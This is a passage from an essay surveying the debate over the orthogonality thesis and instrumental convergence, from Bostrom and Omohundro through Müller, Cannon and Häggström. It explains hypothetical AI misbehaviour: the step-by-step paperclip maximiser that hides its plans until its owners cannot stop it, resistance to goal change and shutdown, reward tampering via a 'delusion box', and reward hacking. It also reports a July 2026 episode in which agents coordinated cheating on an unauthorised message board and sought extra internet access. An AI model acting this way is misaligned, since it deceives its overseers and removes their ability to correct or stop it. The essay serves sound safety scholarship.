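It is a limited one, though. Nobody could build AIXI, because its calculations would never finish, and it would have to simulate a world that contains AIXI itself. Its reward is also fixed by assumption, not as a result of its intelligence. As Müller and Cannon stress, AIXI cannot revise its reward function, so we cannot use it to determine whether an agent that could reflect on its goals would change them.

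AIXI is not quite a paperclip maximiser either, because it responds to a reward signal, and the surest way to get a high reward may be to seize control of that signal. Omohundro described the same problem in a chess robot whose goal is to maximise the number in its games-won register. The robot can increase the number without playing chess. He thought designers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of what happens in the world, but the *orthogonality thesis* entry concedes that AIXI's design would be hard to adapt in that way.

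### Bostrom's thesis and its definition of intelligence

Bostrom's 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, named the claim the orthogonality thesis and gave it its standard wording: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." On a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, nearly every point would represent a possible agent.

The "nearly" matters little in practice, because the exceptions made by Bostrom's Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong don't rule out cruel or pointless goals. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as a wish to be stupid or to impress people who would like it to be stupid. He also excludes goals too complex to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to check.

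By "intelligence" Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He contrasts this with richer ideas of rationality, using the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasure and pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to anything he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, and Bostrom takes no side. The man could still be an excellent planner, booking his dental work for Tuesdays and declining the anaesthetic to save money.

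Intelligence in this instrumental sense can, unsurprisingly, serve any end. Bostrom defends the definition by arguing that this kind of intelligence determines what a machine can do. A system that plans well enough to take over the world is dangerous even if philosophers do not call it rational.

He also argued that his thesis could hold even if Hume's view is wrong and some beliefs, such as the belief that an act is cruel, can motivate people without any desire. An AI might hold such a belief but also have a desire strong enough to override it. It might be extremely intelligent without ever forming beliefs of that sort. Or its makers might build something that has nothing resembling human beliefs and desires, yet still finds effective ways to bring about whatever outcome they chose.

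The reply about overriding desires is hard to reject, since people often know that something is wrong and do it anyway. The idea of a superintelligence without moral beliefs is harder for Bostrom to defend, because his definition of superintelligence covers virtually all domains of interest, and ethics is arguably one of them. A defender can answer that the machine would be good at predicting what people say and do about right and wrong, and would lack only the motive that is supposed to go with moral understanding. But anyone who thinks that fully understanding cruelty includes being moved by it will say that the machine's understanding is incomplete.

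### A recipe for a paperclip seeker

Bostrom warned readers against picturing an AI as a strange person. He quoted Yudkowsky on old science-fiction magazine covers of giant insects carrying off women in torn dresses, as though an insect would find women attractive. The range of possible minds is vast, and all human minds occupy a small corner of it. But this is limited support for the claim that intelligence and goals are independent. The *orthogonality thesis* entry acknowledges that a sceptic could use the same reasoning to show that some possible minds believe 2 + 2 = 5, and such minds might turn out to be feeble.

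A better argument describes how to construct the agent. Suppose that rich aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. They would buy steel, build factories and feed themselves. Now suppose that builders take a system that is good at working out which plan leads to the most paperclips, and connect it to machinery that carries out that plan. Yudkowsky, whom Marks quotes, described this in 2013 as "hooking up that answer to motor output". The resulting agent pursues paperclips without payment. Its builders can replace the paperclip count with a count of cured patients without changing its knowledge of physics, economics and human behaviour.

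Armstrong made a similar argument about oracles, superintelligent AIs that only answer questions. Anyone who could build an oracle could pair it with an AI of ordinary human ability with any goal. The ordinary AI would ask the oracle what each option would lead to and pick the best one for its goal, so the pair would act as a superintelligence with that goal. Someone who denies this is possible has to explain why an oracle could not exist, or why its forecasts would become useless to an agent with the wrong goals.

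One possible explanation is that knowledge depends on values. Nobody can investigate everything, so an intelligent agent has to decide which questions to study. Curiosity helps people decide, but a paperclip seeker lacks it. The entry replies that the agent could study electromagnetism because motors help to make paperclips, and could support open-ended research because such research often pays off. If a person can see that curiosity would lead to more paperclips, a sufficiently intelligent agent could see it too. This reply works for an agent that is already good at judging what will prove useful, but it doesn't explain how a system that cared only about paperclips would become good at it.

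The thesis could also be false in a way that is bad for people. The entry reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave significant probability to only some goals remaining stable in powerful systems that people could build. Perhaps only goals about an AI's own sensory inputs would remain stable, because trainers can check those. Intelligence and goals would then not be independent, and human-friendly goals might be among those that such systems could not keep.

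### Why an agent would protect its goal

Bostrom listed five things that would help agents with very different final goals: survival, keeping the same final goal, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Keeping the same goal is the least obvious, since people change their minds about what matters and often think they are better for it.

An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might learn that its owners plan to make it want stamps instead. It would predict that it will make a billion paperclips if it keeps its goal, and none if it accepts the change. After the change it would make a billion stamps and be entirely satisfied with them, but it has to decide while it still judges outcomes by the number of paperclips, so the stamps count for nothing. In the entry's human parallel, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he would expect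 people to die as a result. An AI can have the same reason to resist a smaller change. Omohundro's example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is an attempt to make the chess robot play checkers as well, which would presumably leave it less time for chess.

The argument applies only to final goals. An AI will drop the instrumental goal of buying steel if aluminium turns out to be cheaper. The argument also assumes that the agent can foresee the change and judges the future by its present goal, which may not be true of a simple system early in its training.

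Even a far-sighted agent would sometimes change its goals. It might come to value promise-keeping in itself so that others would trust it with a deal, or adopt a taste for revenge to deter attackers. It might also change because its existing goal is to become more compassionate, or drop part of a goal that takes up a lot of memory and is very unlikely ever to matter. Bostrom notes that people do much the same when they decide to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake although they feel no such love beforehand.

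The other four instrumental goals have exceptions too. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself there for life and digests part of its brain. Survival may matter less for software than for people, because a program that can make exact copies of itself has little reason to protect any particular one, as long as some copy continues to pursue the goal.

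Some of this behaviour has since appeared in real systems. In July 2026 OpenAI gave AI agents cybersecurity tasks that, by mistake, had no legitimate solution. Investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found that over 1,200 of the agents had set up an unauthorised message board to coordinate their cheating. The agents worked to get better internet access, partly reasoning that it might be generally useful, and some gave up their own computing environments to pass information to others. None of this was in their instructions. The episode is good evidence that agents can seek resources as a means to other goals, but much weaker evidence about goal protection, because nobody was trying to change the agents' goals.

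An AI that protects its goal would be hard to correct, but the same tendency could slow an intelligence explosion. An AI that rewrites itself risks changing its goal by accident, and Omohundro expected such systems to think very carefully before each change. If an AI could not tell whether a more capable successor would share its goal, it would have a reason not to build one, at least until it found a way to check.

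### The paperclip maximiser, step by step

The best-known illustration combines all six premises of the argument for danger. Bostrom used it in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (Bostrom, 2006), which first appeared in 2003. A fuller version follows, with the premises marked.

1. A company builds an AI to run its paperclip factory and gives it the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. For this to happen, a highly capable AI must be able to have such a goal, and the company's methods must be able to produce one (premise 5, in its practical sense).
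2. The AI finds cheaper wire and cuts waste, and its owners are delighted. It then works out that a better planner would make more paperclips, so it sets about improving its own software. It has a reason to do this (premise 6) and the ability (premise 1).
3. Each improvement helps with the next (premise 2), and nothing stops the process until the AI is far more capable than any human (premise 3).
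4. All this takes a few days, during which the owners notice nothing odder than a rise in profits (premise 4).
5. The AI predicts that the owners would switch it off or change its goal if they understood its plans. Either would mean fewer paperclips, so it behaves well until they can no longer stop it (premise 6).
6. It takes over mines, power stations and farmland to make paperclips. People die because the AI has another use for the things they need to live (premise 6 again).

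The AI understands its instructions throughout. It may know exactly what its owners meant, and may use that knowledge to keep them happy in step 5. But it ranks its plans by how many paperclips they produce, not by how well they match what the owners meant.

A more modest goal would not necessarily prevent the disaster. Bostrom considers an AI that wants to make just 32 paperclips. It could then use more resources to check the count and whether each paperclip meets the specification, and then check again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if using resources has no downside for the AI and it has no other use for them, it has no reason to stop. A small penalty for each check would stop it, and so would a goal that counted 99 per cent certainty as success.

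Step 6 also assumes that no rival is strong enough to stop the AI, which is more likely after a fast takeoff than after a slow one.

### What could exist and what people would build

Most arguments from this period support the possibility reading of orthogonality. AIXI shows that a formula can combine the highest skill with any reward, and the recipe for a paperclip seeker suggests that a real machine could do something similar. Bostrom writes in a footnote that the thesis means such combinations are logically possible but does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal.

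He did offer three ways to predict what goals an actual AI would have. If its designers are competent, it will have the goals they intended. If they copied it from a person's brain, it may inherit that person's motives. And whatever its final goal, it will probably pursue the usual instrumental ones. The first two require facts about how people build the AI, and the thesis does not supply those facts.

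Armstrong went furthest towards the practical reading. He began with human scientists, whose ethics have ranged from Darwin's humanity to the bombing campaign of the gifted mathematician Ted Kaczynski. People have had widely varied goals, and he argued that anyone who could build a human-level AI could give it any of them. He added that designers could go beyond human goals by including a component that threatens the rest of the system unless it meets some target, much as a gunman can make a hostage do almost anything. If high intelligence always led to the same few goals, designers who wanted a different result would have to fail every time, even when they knew of the problem and tried to prevent it.

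Armstrong's argument makes it hard to believe that every superintelligence would be good whatever its makers did. But the fact that someone could build a paperclip maximiser on purpose does not show that a company would build one by accident while trying to make a considerate assistant. Armstrong accepted most of this. He wrote that his results made the orthogonality thesis more likely for AIs that people could build but did not prove it, and that the thesis was useful to designers mainly as a warning not to count on intelligence to produce good goals.

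*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that many readers took the thesis to mean something much stronger. Its author polled people in effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. In one poll, 14 of 16 respondents said the thesis implied little or no relationship between intelligence and goals, although 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility when the wording was different. The stronger belief makes disaster look almost certain, because hardly any goal picked at random from all possible goals would allow people to survive. But nobody picks an AI's goals at random, and most developers want to avoid building machines that kill everyone.

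Bostrom's one claim that bears on what developers would produce is that a superintelligence that cared only about the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. That is plausible if programmers have to write the goal down, since a definition of pi fits on one line and nobody has managed to define human welfare. Developers of large language models instead train a system on human writing and then adjust its behaviour, and the length of a goal's definition is a poor guide to which goals that process will produce.

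## 2011 to 2022: critics who tie intelligence to human life and values

Some AI researchers dismissed the paperclip maximiser as too stupid to be dangerous. They thought a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would surely notice that nobody wanted the world turned into paperclips. Others argued that intelligence depends on a body, a culture or an upbringing, and doubted that it could grow explosively on its own or take on whatever goal a programmer gave it.

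### Smiling faces

The first objection came out of a dispute that began in 2001, when Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed building superintelligent machines that would love people. Engineers would train simple systems to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then use those systems to reward a more capable machine. Yudkowsky replied that the machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces if the recognisers classified them as happy people.

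Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called Yudkowsky's scenario contradictory because the AI had to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. Hibbard added that even simple neural networks could learn the difference.

They can if someone shows them examples of both. Otherwise the training examples don't settle the question. Suppose pictures differ in only three yes-or-no features, which makes eight kinds of picture and 256 ways to sort them into "happy" and "not happy". If an AI sees correct labels for five kinds, eight ways of sorting still fit those labels, and they disagree about each of the other three kinds. Which one the AI adopts depends on how it learns. Real pictures have far more features, so even a million examples may not rule out the smiley face if none of them contains one.

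Yudkowsky's more important reply was that the AI need not be making a mistake. It may know exactly how a smiley face differs from a happy person, but its reward comes from the recogniser, which gives both the same score. Similarly, a salesman paid for each signed contract can tell whether a customer is satisfied, but he is paid for the signature either way. In a later version, in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), the AI first makes real people smile, so its builders think the method works. It switches to smiley faces only when it has the technology to make them in bulk.

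Hibbard went on to study a formal case of the same problem. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, discusses an argument by the researchers Ring and Orseau about an agent that might find a "delusion box", a device for rewriting its own observations. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and inside the box the agent always sees a 1. Let *p* be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and *r* the average reward it expects without it. Going for the box is worth at least *p*. Ignoring it is worth at most *rp* + (1 − *p*). The agent will therefore choose the box whenever

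p > 1 / (2 − r)

If honest work earns an average of 0.8, the agent will choose the box once it is about 83 per cent sure that the box exists. It can explore until it is that sure, so learning more about its situation leads it to choose the illusion.

Hibbard's remedy was to base the agent's goal on its model of the world instead of on what it observes. He gave the example of his dogs, which were out of sight as he wrote but which he believed were resting in the kitchen. He cared about how they were rather than what he could see. In the same paper, he proved that, under some usual assumptions, agents will not choose to change their own goals, as Omohundro had argued informally.

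Hibbard had accepted much of the warning by the time he wrote *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014), which credits Yudkowsky with being at the forefront of it. He argues that an AI told to maximise profits would kill or steal if it could avoid the legal consequences, so its designers must include social norms in its instructions. He proposes an AI that learns a model of each person to predict how that person would rate possible futures, from 0 to 1. The AI would use people's present values, so it could not raise its score by making people easier to please.

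### Understanding without caring

Richard Loosemore of Wells College took Hibbard's original objection further in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). He discusses a superintelligence that is told to maximise human happiness and decides to rewire people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore points out that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this.

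He also claimed that the story contradicts itself. An advanced AI would know that its concepts are imprecise, that its estimates can be wrong, and that it has to cut its searches short. When its programmers tell it that the jars result from a design error, it ought to take them seriously, but the story works only if it replies "I don't care". Loosemore called the assumption behind this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He thought an AI that knew it was fallible but acted as if it were not would soon notice the conflict and redesign itself.

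But Loosemore's argument treats two kinds of error as one. The AI might be wrong about whether the jars would produce the score it expects, and correcting that error would help it maximise the score. The programmers are telling it that they gave it the wrong score to maximise. It can accept this and keep maximising the same score. Similarly, people know that sexual desire evolved because it leads to children, and they use contraception without feeling that they have contradicted themselves.

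Loosemore's argument about safeguards was stronger. Yudkowsky had suggested an AI that compares its goals with what its programmers say they intended, but worried that it might rewire the programmers' brains to make them approve. Loosemore asked why an AI instructed to consult its programmers first would rewire their brains before doing so. An AI that treats permission as a condition for acting would have no reason to, but one that treats approval as a quantity to maximise might. Both designs are possible, so the outcome depends on which one people build, and Loosemore had no good grounds for concluding that even the worst-designed AI would repair itself.

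Anyone who replies that understanding is not the same as caring also concedes that designers do not have to spell out every human value for a superintelligence that would know what people meant. They have to get it to act on what it knows. Defenders of the warning used to say that this knowledge would arrive too late. Programmers would have to set the goals of a fairly simple first AI, which could not yet understand what they meant, and by the time it could, it would be protecting the goals it already had. Large language models have weakened this argument, since they understand most ordinary requests long before they are superintelligent and their developers can use that understanding in training. A model may still understand a request without being motivated to carry it out. Whether it is motivated depends on how developers train it, not on how intelligence is defined.

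Loosemore guessed better than most how AI would work. He thought the frightening scenarios assumed a machine that reasons in explicit logical statements and maximises a single number. He preferred systems in which very many weak constraints together determine the outcome, and noted that about seven billion working examples of these existed, all of them human, while the logical kind had none. Large language models, being neural networks, are closer to the kind he preferred, but the underlying problem remains. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* repeats Hibbard and Loosemore's objection, but grants that AI systems trained by reward do exploit loopholes in how the reward is defined.

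### Chollet and the self-improving civilisation

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, criticized the growth half of the argument in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always fitted to a situation. An octopus's intelligence is suited to living as an octopus, and a human brain transplanted into an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He also argued that intelligence depends on culture, writing that children who grow up in the wild never develop human intelligence and that a clever person born 10,000 years ago would have had few cultural resources to draw on.

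Chollet argued that if the brain mattered most, people with extraordinary IQs would solve problems that nobody else could and take over the world, which they don't. He thought most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. In his view, civilisation has improved itself for thousands of years without an intelligence explosion because whenever one part gets better, some other part holds it back. He expected AI to join this process, and thought a superhuman AI would be no more able than any one person to build something greater than itself.

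Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had denied that general intelligence exists, citing a theorem that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that this average includes worlds without any patterns, and ours has plenty. Suppose a coin has landed heads *M* times and tails *N* times. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of heads on the next toss at

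(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After a thousand heads in a row, Laplace's rule puts the probability of another head at 1,001/1,002, or 99.9 per cent. Someone who thought every possible sequence equally likely would still say 50 per cent. A third forecaster, who always says 73 per cent, is exactly right only for a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time. Laplace's rule soon does nearly as well on that coin and also works on others. A person can spot patterns that the rule misses, such as strict alternation. Generality comes in degrees, and the theorem gives no reason to think that humans are as general as possible.

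On culture, Yudkowsky cited the game of Go. Human masters learn from one another and from centuries of recorded games. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, learned to play far better than any of them in three days, given only the rules and playing only against itself. Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why an AI could not learn to reason or do science in much the same way. One possible reason is that AlphaGo Zero could learn from millions of games because the rules of Go determine who won each one, while no rule can immediately determine whether a theory in economics is right.

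His answer about exceptional people was stronger. Einstein's brain was neither a hundred times larger nor ten thousand times faster than other people's, so we can't infer from his life what such a brain could do. Likewise, it would be a mistake to conclude that no human could reach the Moon because the cleverest chimpanzees do not build rockets.

Yudkowsky also doubted that large groups make good use of their members' brains. In 1999, for example, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. Chollet had written that brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. In response, Yudkowsky imagined running AI researchers' minds a thousand times faster while the computers for their experiments ran at normal speed. He thought progress might speed up only fifty-fold, but it would hardly stay the same.

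Yudkowsky had less to say about diminishing returns. Chollet claimed that self-improving systems never achieve exponential growth in practice, and Yudkowsky pointed to the world economy, which has long done so. This refutes the claim as Chollet worded it, but the economy takes decades to double, so it is not a model for a fast takeoff. Chollet also wrote that physics progressed no faster from 1950 to 2000 than in the half-century before, although the later physicists could build on all the earlier discoveries. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science but blamed bureaucracy, which he did not expect to hamper a single AI. His reply contains no evidence that bureaucracy was the main cause.

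AI results since 2017 count against Chollet's claim that AI systems are extremely narrow. His examples were programs that could play Go or sort images and do nothing else. In July 2025, general-purpose language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Such models also write software, translate, and answer questions about medicine or law.

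Chollet's point about culture still holds, because these systems learned from human writing and build on human results. The systems' own results also do not support a single scale of intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that even the most capable AI will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that excellent results on one kind of task do not show broad ability.

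The results in mathematics also don't refute Chollet's argument about bottlenecks. A computer can check a formal proof, so mathematics now has an automatic test of success similar to the one in Go. But testing a protein takes laboratory work, and testing a new way of training AI takes a training run. If such tests stay slow, AI could far surpass people at proving theorems without setting off a fast takeoff.

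### Mitchell on goals that have to develop

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubted that anyone could insert a goal into a finished intellect. In the *New York Times* in 2019 she objected that the superintelligence of these scenarios was oddly mechanical, surpassing people in general but lacking their common sense. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) she listed the belief that intelligence is all in the brain as one of four fallacies in thinking about AI. She applied these ideas to Bostrom's thesis in a 2022 column, Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*

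Mitchell accepted that machines misread instructions. One programmer connected his robot vacuum cleaner to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised bumps to the front bumper, and the machine took to driving backwards. But she thought the fears about superintelligence rested on a mistaken picture of intelligence. Her argument can be set out in four steps:

1. In humans, intelligence is deeply interconnected with goals, values, a sense of self and a particular social and cultural environment.
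2. Nothing in current psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility of intelligence without these things.
3. A generally intelligent AI would therefore probably have similar connections.
4. So people could not easily insert its goals, which would have to develop through a social and cultural upbringing.

The weak step is from 2 to 3. Psychologists and neuroscientists study humans and other animals, all of which evolved with needs of their own, so they would never have come across an intelligence without such needs, even if one is possible. A zoologist in 1850 could have said that every animal able to take off from the ground and stay in the air flaps its wings, but that would have been a poor reason to expect aeroplanes to flap theirs. Mitchell adds that belief in a "pure intelligence" has led to many failed predictions in AI. That is a reason to distrust confident forecasts, but the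 predictions could have failed because such an intelligence is harder to build than expected, rather than impossible.

Even if step 4 is correct, the resulting goals need not be good. Two children who grow up on the same street can become a nurse and a swindler. Bostrom's thesis also doesn't require anyone to insert a goal into a finished mind. An AI that acquired a taste for paperclips during a long education would fit it equally well. Mitchell's argument therefore has little force against the possibility reading. It is more useful against the practical reading, because it casts doubt on stories in which a programmer types in a goal. Developers who train large language models on human writing do something closer to what she described. This is not wholly reassuring, because they may not know what goals a model has developed, as they would if they had typed them in.

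Mitchell's 2022 account of what machines can do is out of date. She considered getting machines to grasp humanlike concepts the most important open problem in AI, and said that no attempt to teach machines ethics had been particularly useful in helping them reason about real situations. By 2026 even *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, which shares much of her view of intelligence, credited language models with absorbing enough from human writing to focus on what is relevant. Current models have much of the common sense that Mitchell thought was missing, but it is less dependable than a person's.

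Her view of intelligence does not depend on those judgements, and she has kept to it. In a 2024 essay for *Science* about artificial general intelligence, she again contrasted two ideas of intelligence. The idea common among AI researchers is that intelligence is the pursuit of a goal, while many cognitive scientists see it as closely tied to bodies and cultures.

### Pinker on the wish for power

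Like Bostrom, the psychologist Steven Pinker sharply separates intelligence from goals, but he finds the separation reassuring. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he describes intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and says the goal itself comes from elsewhere. People often want to dominate their rivals because they descend from creatures that competed to survive and reproduce. Engineers design AI for other purposes, so Pinker sees no reason why a machine good at solving problems should also want to rule. He accepts premise 5, the orthogonality thesis, but rejects premise 6, that most final goals give an agent reasons to seek power.

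Pinker also agrees with Loosemore that a superintelligence would not fill the world with paperclips, because balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with his first point, because if goals come from outside intelligence, an AI could work out exactly what a speaker means without having the goal of doing it.

His objection to premise 6 would succeed if the premise assumed a love of power, but the premise treats power only as a means. In an example from Stuart Russell, a robot told to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, thinks the robot would also need an instruction to let nothing get in the way of its task, and that without one it has no concern for its own existence. Bruiger believes that continued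 existence is the final goal of every true agent, and that this goal comes from being a living thing that must keep itself going.

Bruiger is right that having a task is not enough to make a machine resist being shut down. A vending machine has a task, and it does not resist being unplugged. But a system that compares plans by how likely they are to succeed has some reason to avoid plans in which someone stops it, even if it is not alive and was never told to survive. Developers have a commercial motive to build such systems, because they want agents that can finish long jobs despite setbacks.

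People sometimes credit AI with more initiative than it has. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) opens with the historian Yuval Noah Harari telling a television audience that GPT-4, unable to solve a CAPTCHA, went to the website Taskrabbit to hire a human. Mitchell investigated the incident in 2023 and found that a human tester had steered the model towards Taskrabbit and operated the site for it. The essay argues that such stories reveal more about people than about language models.

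That explanation does not fit the OpenAI agents of July 2026, which sought better internet access although nobody had told them to. They may well not have wanted power for its own sake, as Pinker would expect, but they sought more because it seemed useful.

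## 2021 to 2026: whether a superintelligence would revise its goals

In 2021 Müller and Cannon argued that anyone who expects a machine to surpass people at every kind of thinking should also expect it to surpass them at questioning goals. A law student who has always wanted to be a barrister, for example, may ask herself whether the life would suit her, decide that it wouldn't, and leave. Müller and Cannon thought the argument that such a machine would be dangerous used the word "intelligence" in two senses. Unlike Chollet and Mitchell, they did not rely on claims about bodies or culture.

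### One word in two senses

Müller and Cannon labelled the senses *g* for general intelligence and *i* for instrumental intelligence:

1. Superintelligent(*g*) AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence(*i*) can go with any goals.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises in this form, but in their view it does not follow that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. Concluding that it does is the same kind of mistake as reasoning that feathers are light and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark. One might reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon answer that premise 2 would then cover only part of a superintelligence's abilities, and the rest might still affect its goals.

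To repair the argument, a defender has to use "intelligence" in the same sense in both premises. If that sense is general intelligence, which the critics take to include reflecting on goals, they find premise 2 hard to believe. A defender would have to hold that a superintelligence could not reflect on its goals, or would not, or would never change them as a result, or would change them and carry on as before. But humans sometimes reflect, revise their goals and act accordingly, which shows that a general intelligence can do so. Orthogonality, however, requires only that some highly intelligent agent could keep a bizarre goal, and many clever people have pursued pointless goals, such as feuds, until they died.

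If intelligence means instrumental intelligence, the problem is with premise 1. A chess program finds excellent moves, but it has no information about the world beyond its 64 squares, not even what the pieces look like, and no legal move disables an off switch. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous because it can stop considering moves and consider power supplies, computers and people instead. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame, where the frame is whatever an agent treats as relevant to its problem. An adult playing chess with a small child widens it by remembering that the game is meant to be fun, and may let the child win. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI that can widen its frame far enough to see people as a threat to its chess would never consider whether chess matters more than people.

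Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary Go program, AlphaGo+++. Defenders of the argument assume that it could think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon consider this distinction arbitrary.

One of their own examples suggests that it isn't. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out orders, and general intelligence to an army's general, who decides which battles matter. The general has a much wider frame and may give up a battle, but her goal is still to win the war. Power supplies are relevant to winning at Go whether or not Go is worth playing, so an AI could discover the importance of electricity without questioning its final goal.

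Müller and Cannon also considered two assumptions that might save the argument. The first is relativism. If no goal is better than any other, an AI has nothing to discover by reflecting on its goals. They reply that a relativist could call human extinction a risk only "in my ethics", and could not discuss the matter with anyone who welcomed it. This reply is too quick, because people who think morality has no objective basis argue about it all the time, and nearly everyone would rather not be killed. The second assumption is that an AI might understand what is right but have no motive to do it. Müller and Cannon thought this would need a good deal of defence, and it is the option their critics took up.

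They concluded that there was not yet a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligence, though they acknowledged that they might be wrong. They also accepted that a highly capable AI without general intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals and might sometimes do so. But it would have to judge any new goal by the one it already had, which is the usual argument for goal preservation.

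An AI's existing goal would occasionally give it a reason to adopt a different one. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip within reach. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as Sweden's highest mountain. The maximiser adopts the new goal because doing so will lead to more paperclips.

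Häggström also answers the charge about AlphaGo+++. He argues that a superintelligence can consider the claim that the Moon is made of green cheese without concluding that it is true, and can likewise consider the claim that killing all humans has "negative utility". If utility means games of Go won, the AI will reject the claim, because killing everyone has no negative utility as long as the number of wins stays the same. If utility means pleasure minus suffering, the AI may well accept the claim, but it has no reason to care about it.

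The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not outgrow its goal of making paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable goal of that kind, which is part of what his critics dispute.

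Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, added that the orthogonality thesis concerns intelligence and final goals, not intelligence and moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no interest in acting on them. In a summary of the article, Dung explains goal preservation with the example of a football player whose only goal is for her team, the Reds, to win on Saturday. Their chance of winning is 60 per cent. If she accepts an offer to turn her into a Blues supporter, she may play for the other side, and the Reds' chance might fall to 40 per cent. She refuses because she judges the offer by her current goal.

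Suppose someone who cares only about the Reds is convinced that the Blues deserve to win, because the Reds have cheated all season. She has learned a moral fact, but it gives her no reason to switch sides because she doesn't already care about fairness.

People care about fairness, and they change their final goals. Dung offers two explanations of why a superintelligence might differ. The first is that people's final goals may be only their basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. This is hard to accept, since hunger strikers refuse food for a cause. The second is that many AI systems get their final goals from a process separate from their reasoning, which may not be true of humans.

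That process is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever earns the most reward. Developers can use it to train a system to excel at maximising almost any reward, even a silly one. Dung mentions video-game programs that learned to collect points in unintended ways, such as going round in circles indefinitely. Such results are better evidence for the practical reading of orthogonality than any thought experiment, but they come from narrow tasks. Dung leaves open whether such a wide range of rewards could also produce an agent able to handle complex tasks across the real world.

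### Goals that don't settle the question

The footballer has one clear goal, and it does all the judging. The argument is less secure without one.

Her goal might be vague. Suppose the club splits into two teams, each with half the players and each calling itself the Reds. She wants her team to win, but that goal doesn't determine which team is now hers. She has to work out what she wants, and she can't do that by asking which answer will help her team.

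She might also have several goals. A youth coach, for example, might want to win matches and also want the children to enjoy themselves. One training plan scores 9 out of 10 for winning and 2 for enjoyment, and another scores 5 and 8. If the two goals count equally, the second plan is better by 6.5 to 5.5. If winning counts for 70 per cent, the first is better by 6.9 to 5.9. A coach who has settled on 70 per cent in effect has a single goal with two parts, and has as much reason as the footballer to protect it. Without a settled figure, the coach has no fixed standard for judging a change, and choosing a figure means reflecting on final goals, as Müller and Cannon expected.

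Even the undecided coach has no reason to adopt a plan that brings neither wins nor enjoyment, because it is worse however he weighs the two. Goal preservation therefore still rules out any change that an agent would see as a loss no matter how it resolved its uncertainty. An AI with conflicting goals of profit and market share might settle on either or on some mixture, but nothing in that conflict would lead it to care about people. If it already cared about people a little, reflection could increase or reduce that concern. Developers train large language models to be helpful, honest and harmless. These goals can conflict, so the models may resemble the coach more than the footballer.

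A third kind of agent wants different things at different times. Bostrom thought that Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays could still be an excellent planner. The philosopher Sharon Street doubted this in one version of the case. Her character Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Her preferences before Tuesday conflict with her preferences on the day. Which set prevails depends on which one she first acts on to block the other, not on which is wiser. A paperclip maximiser avoids this problem because its goal stays the same over time.

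### From unclear goals to everyone's goals

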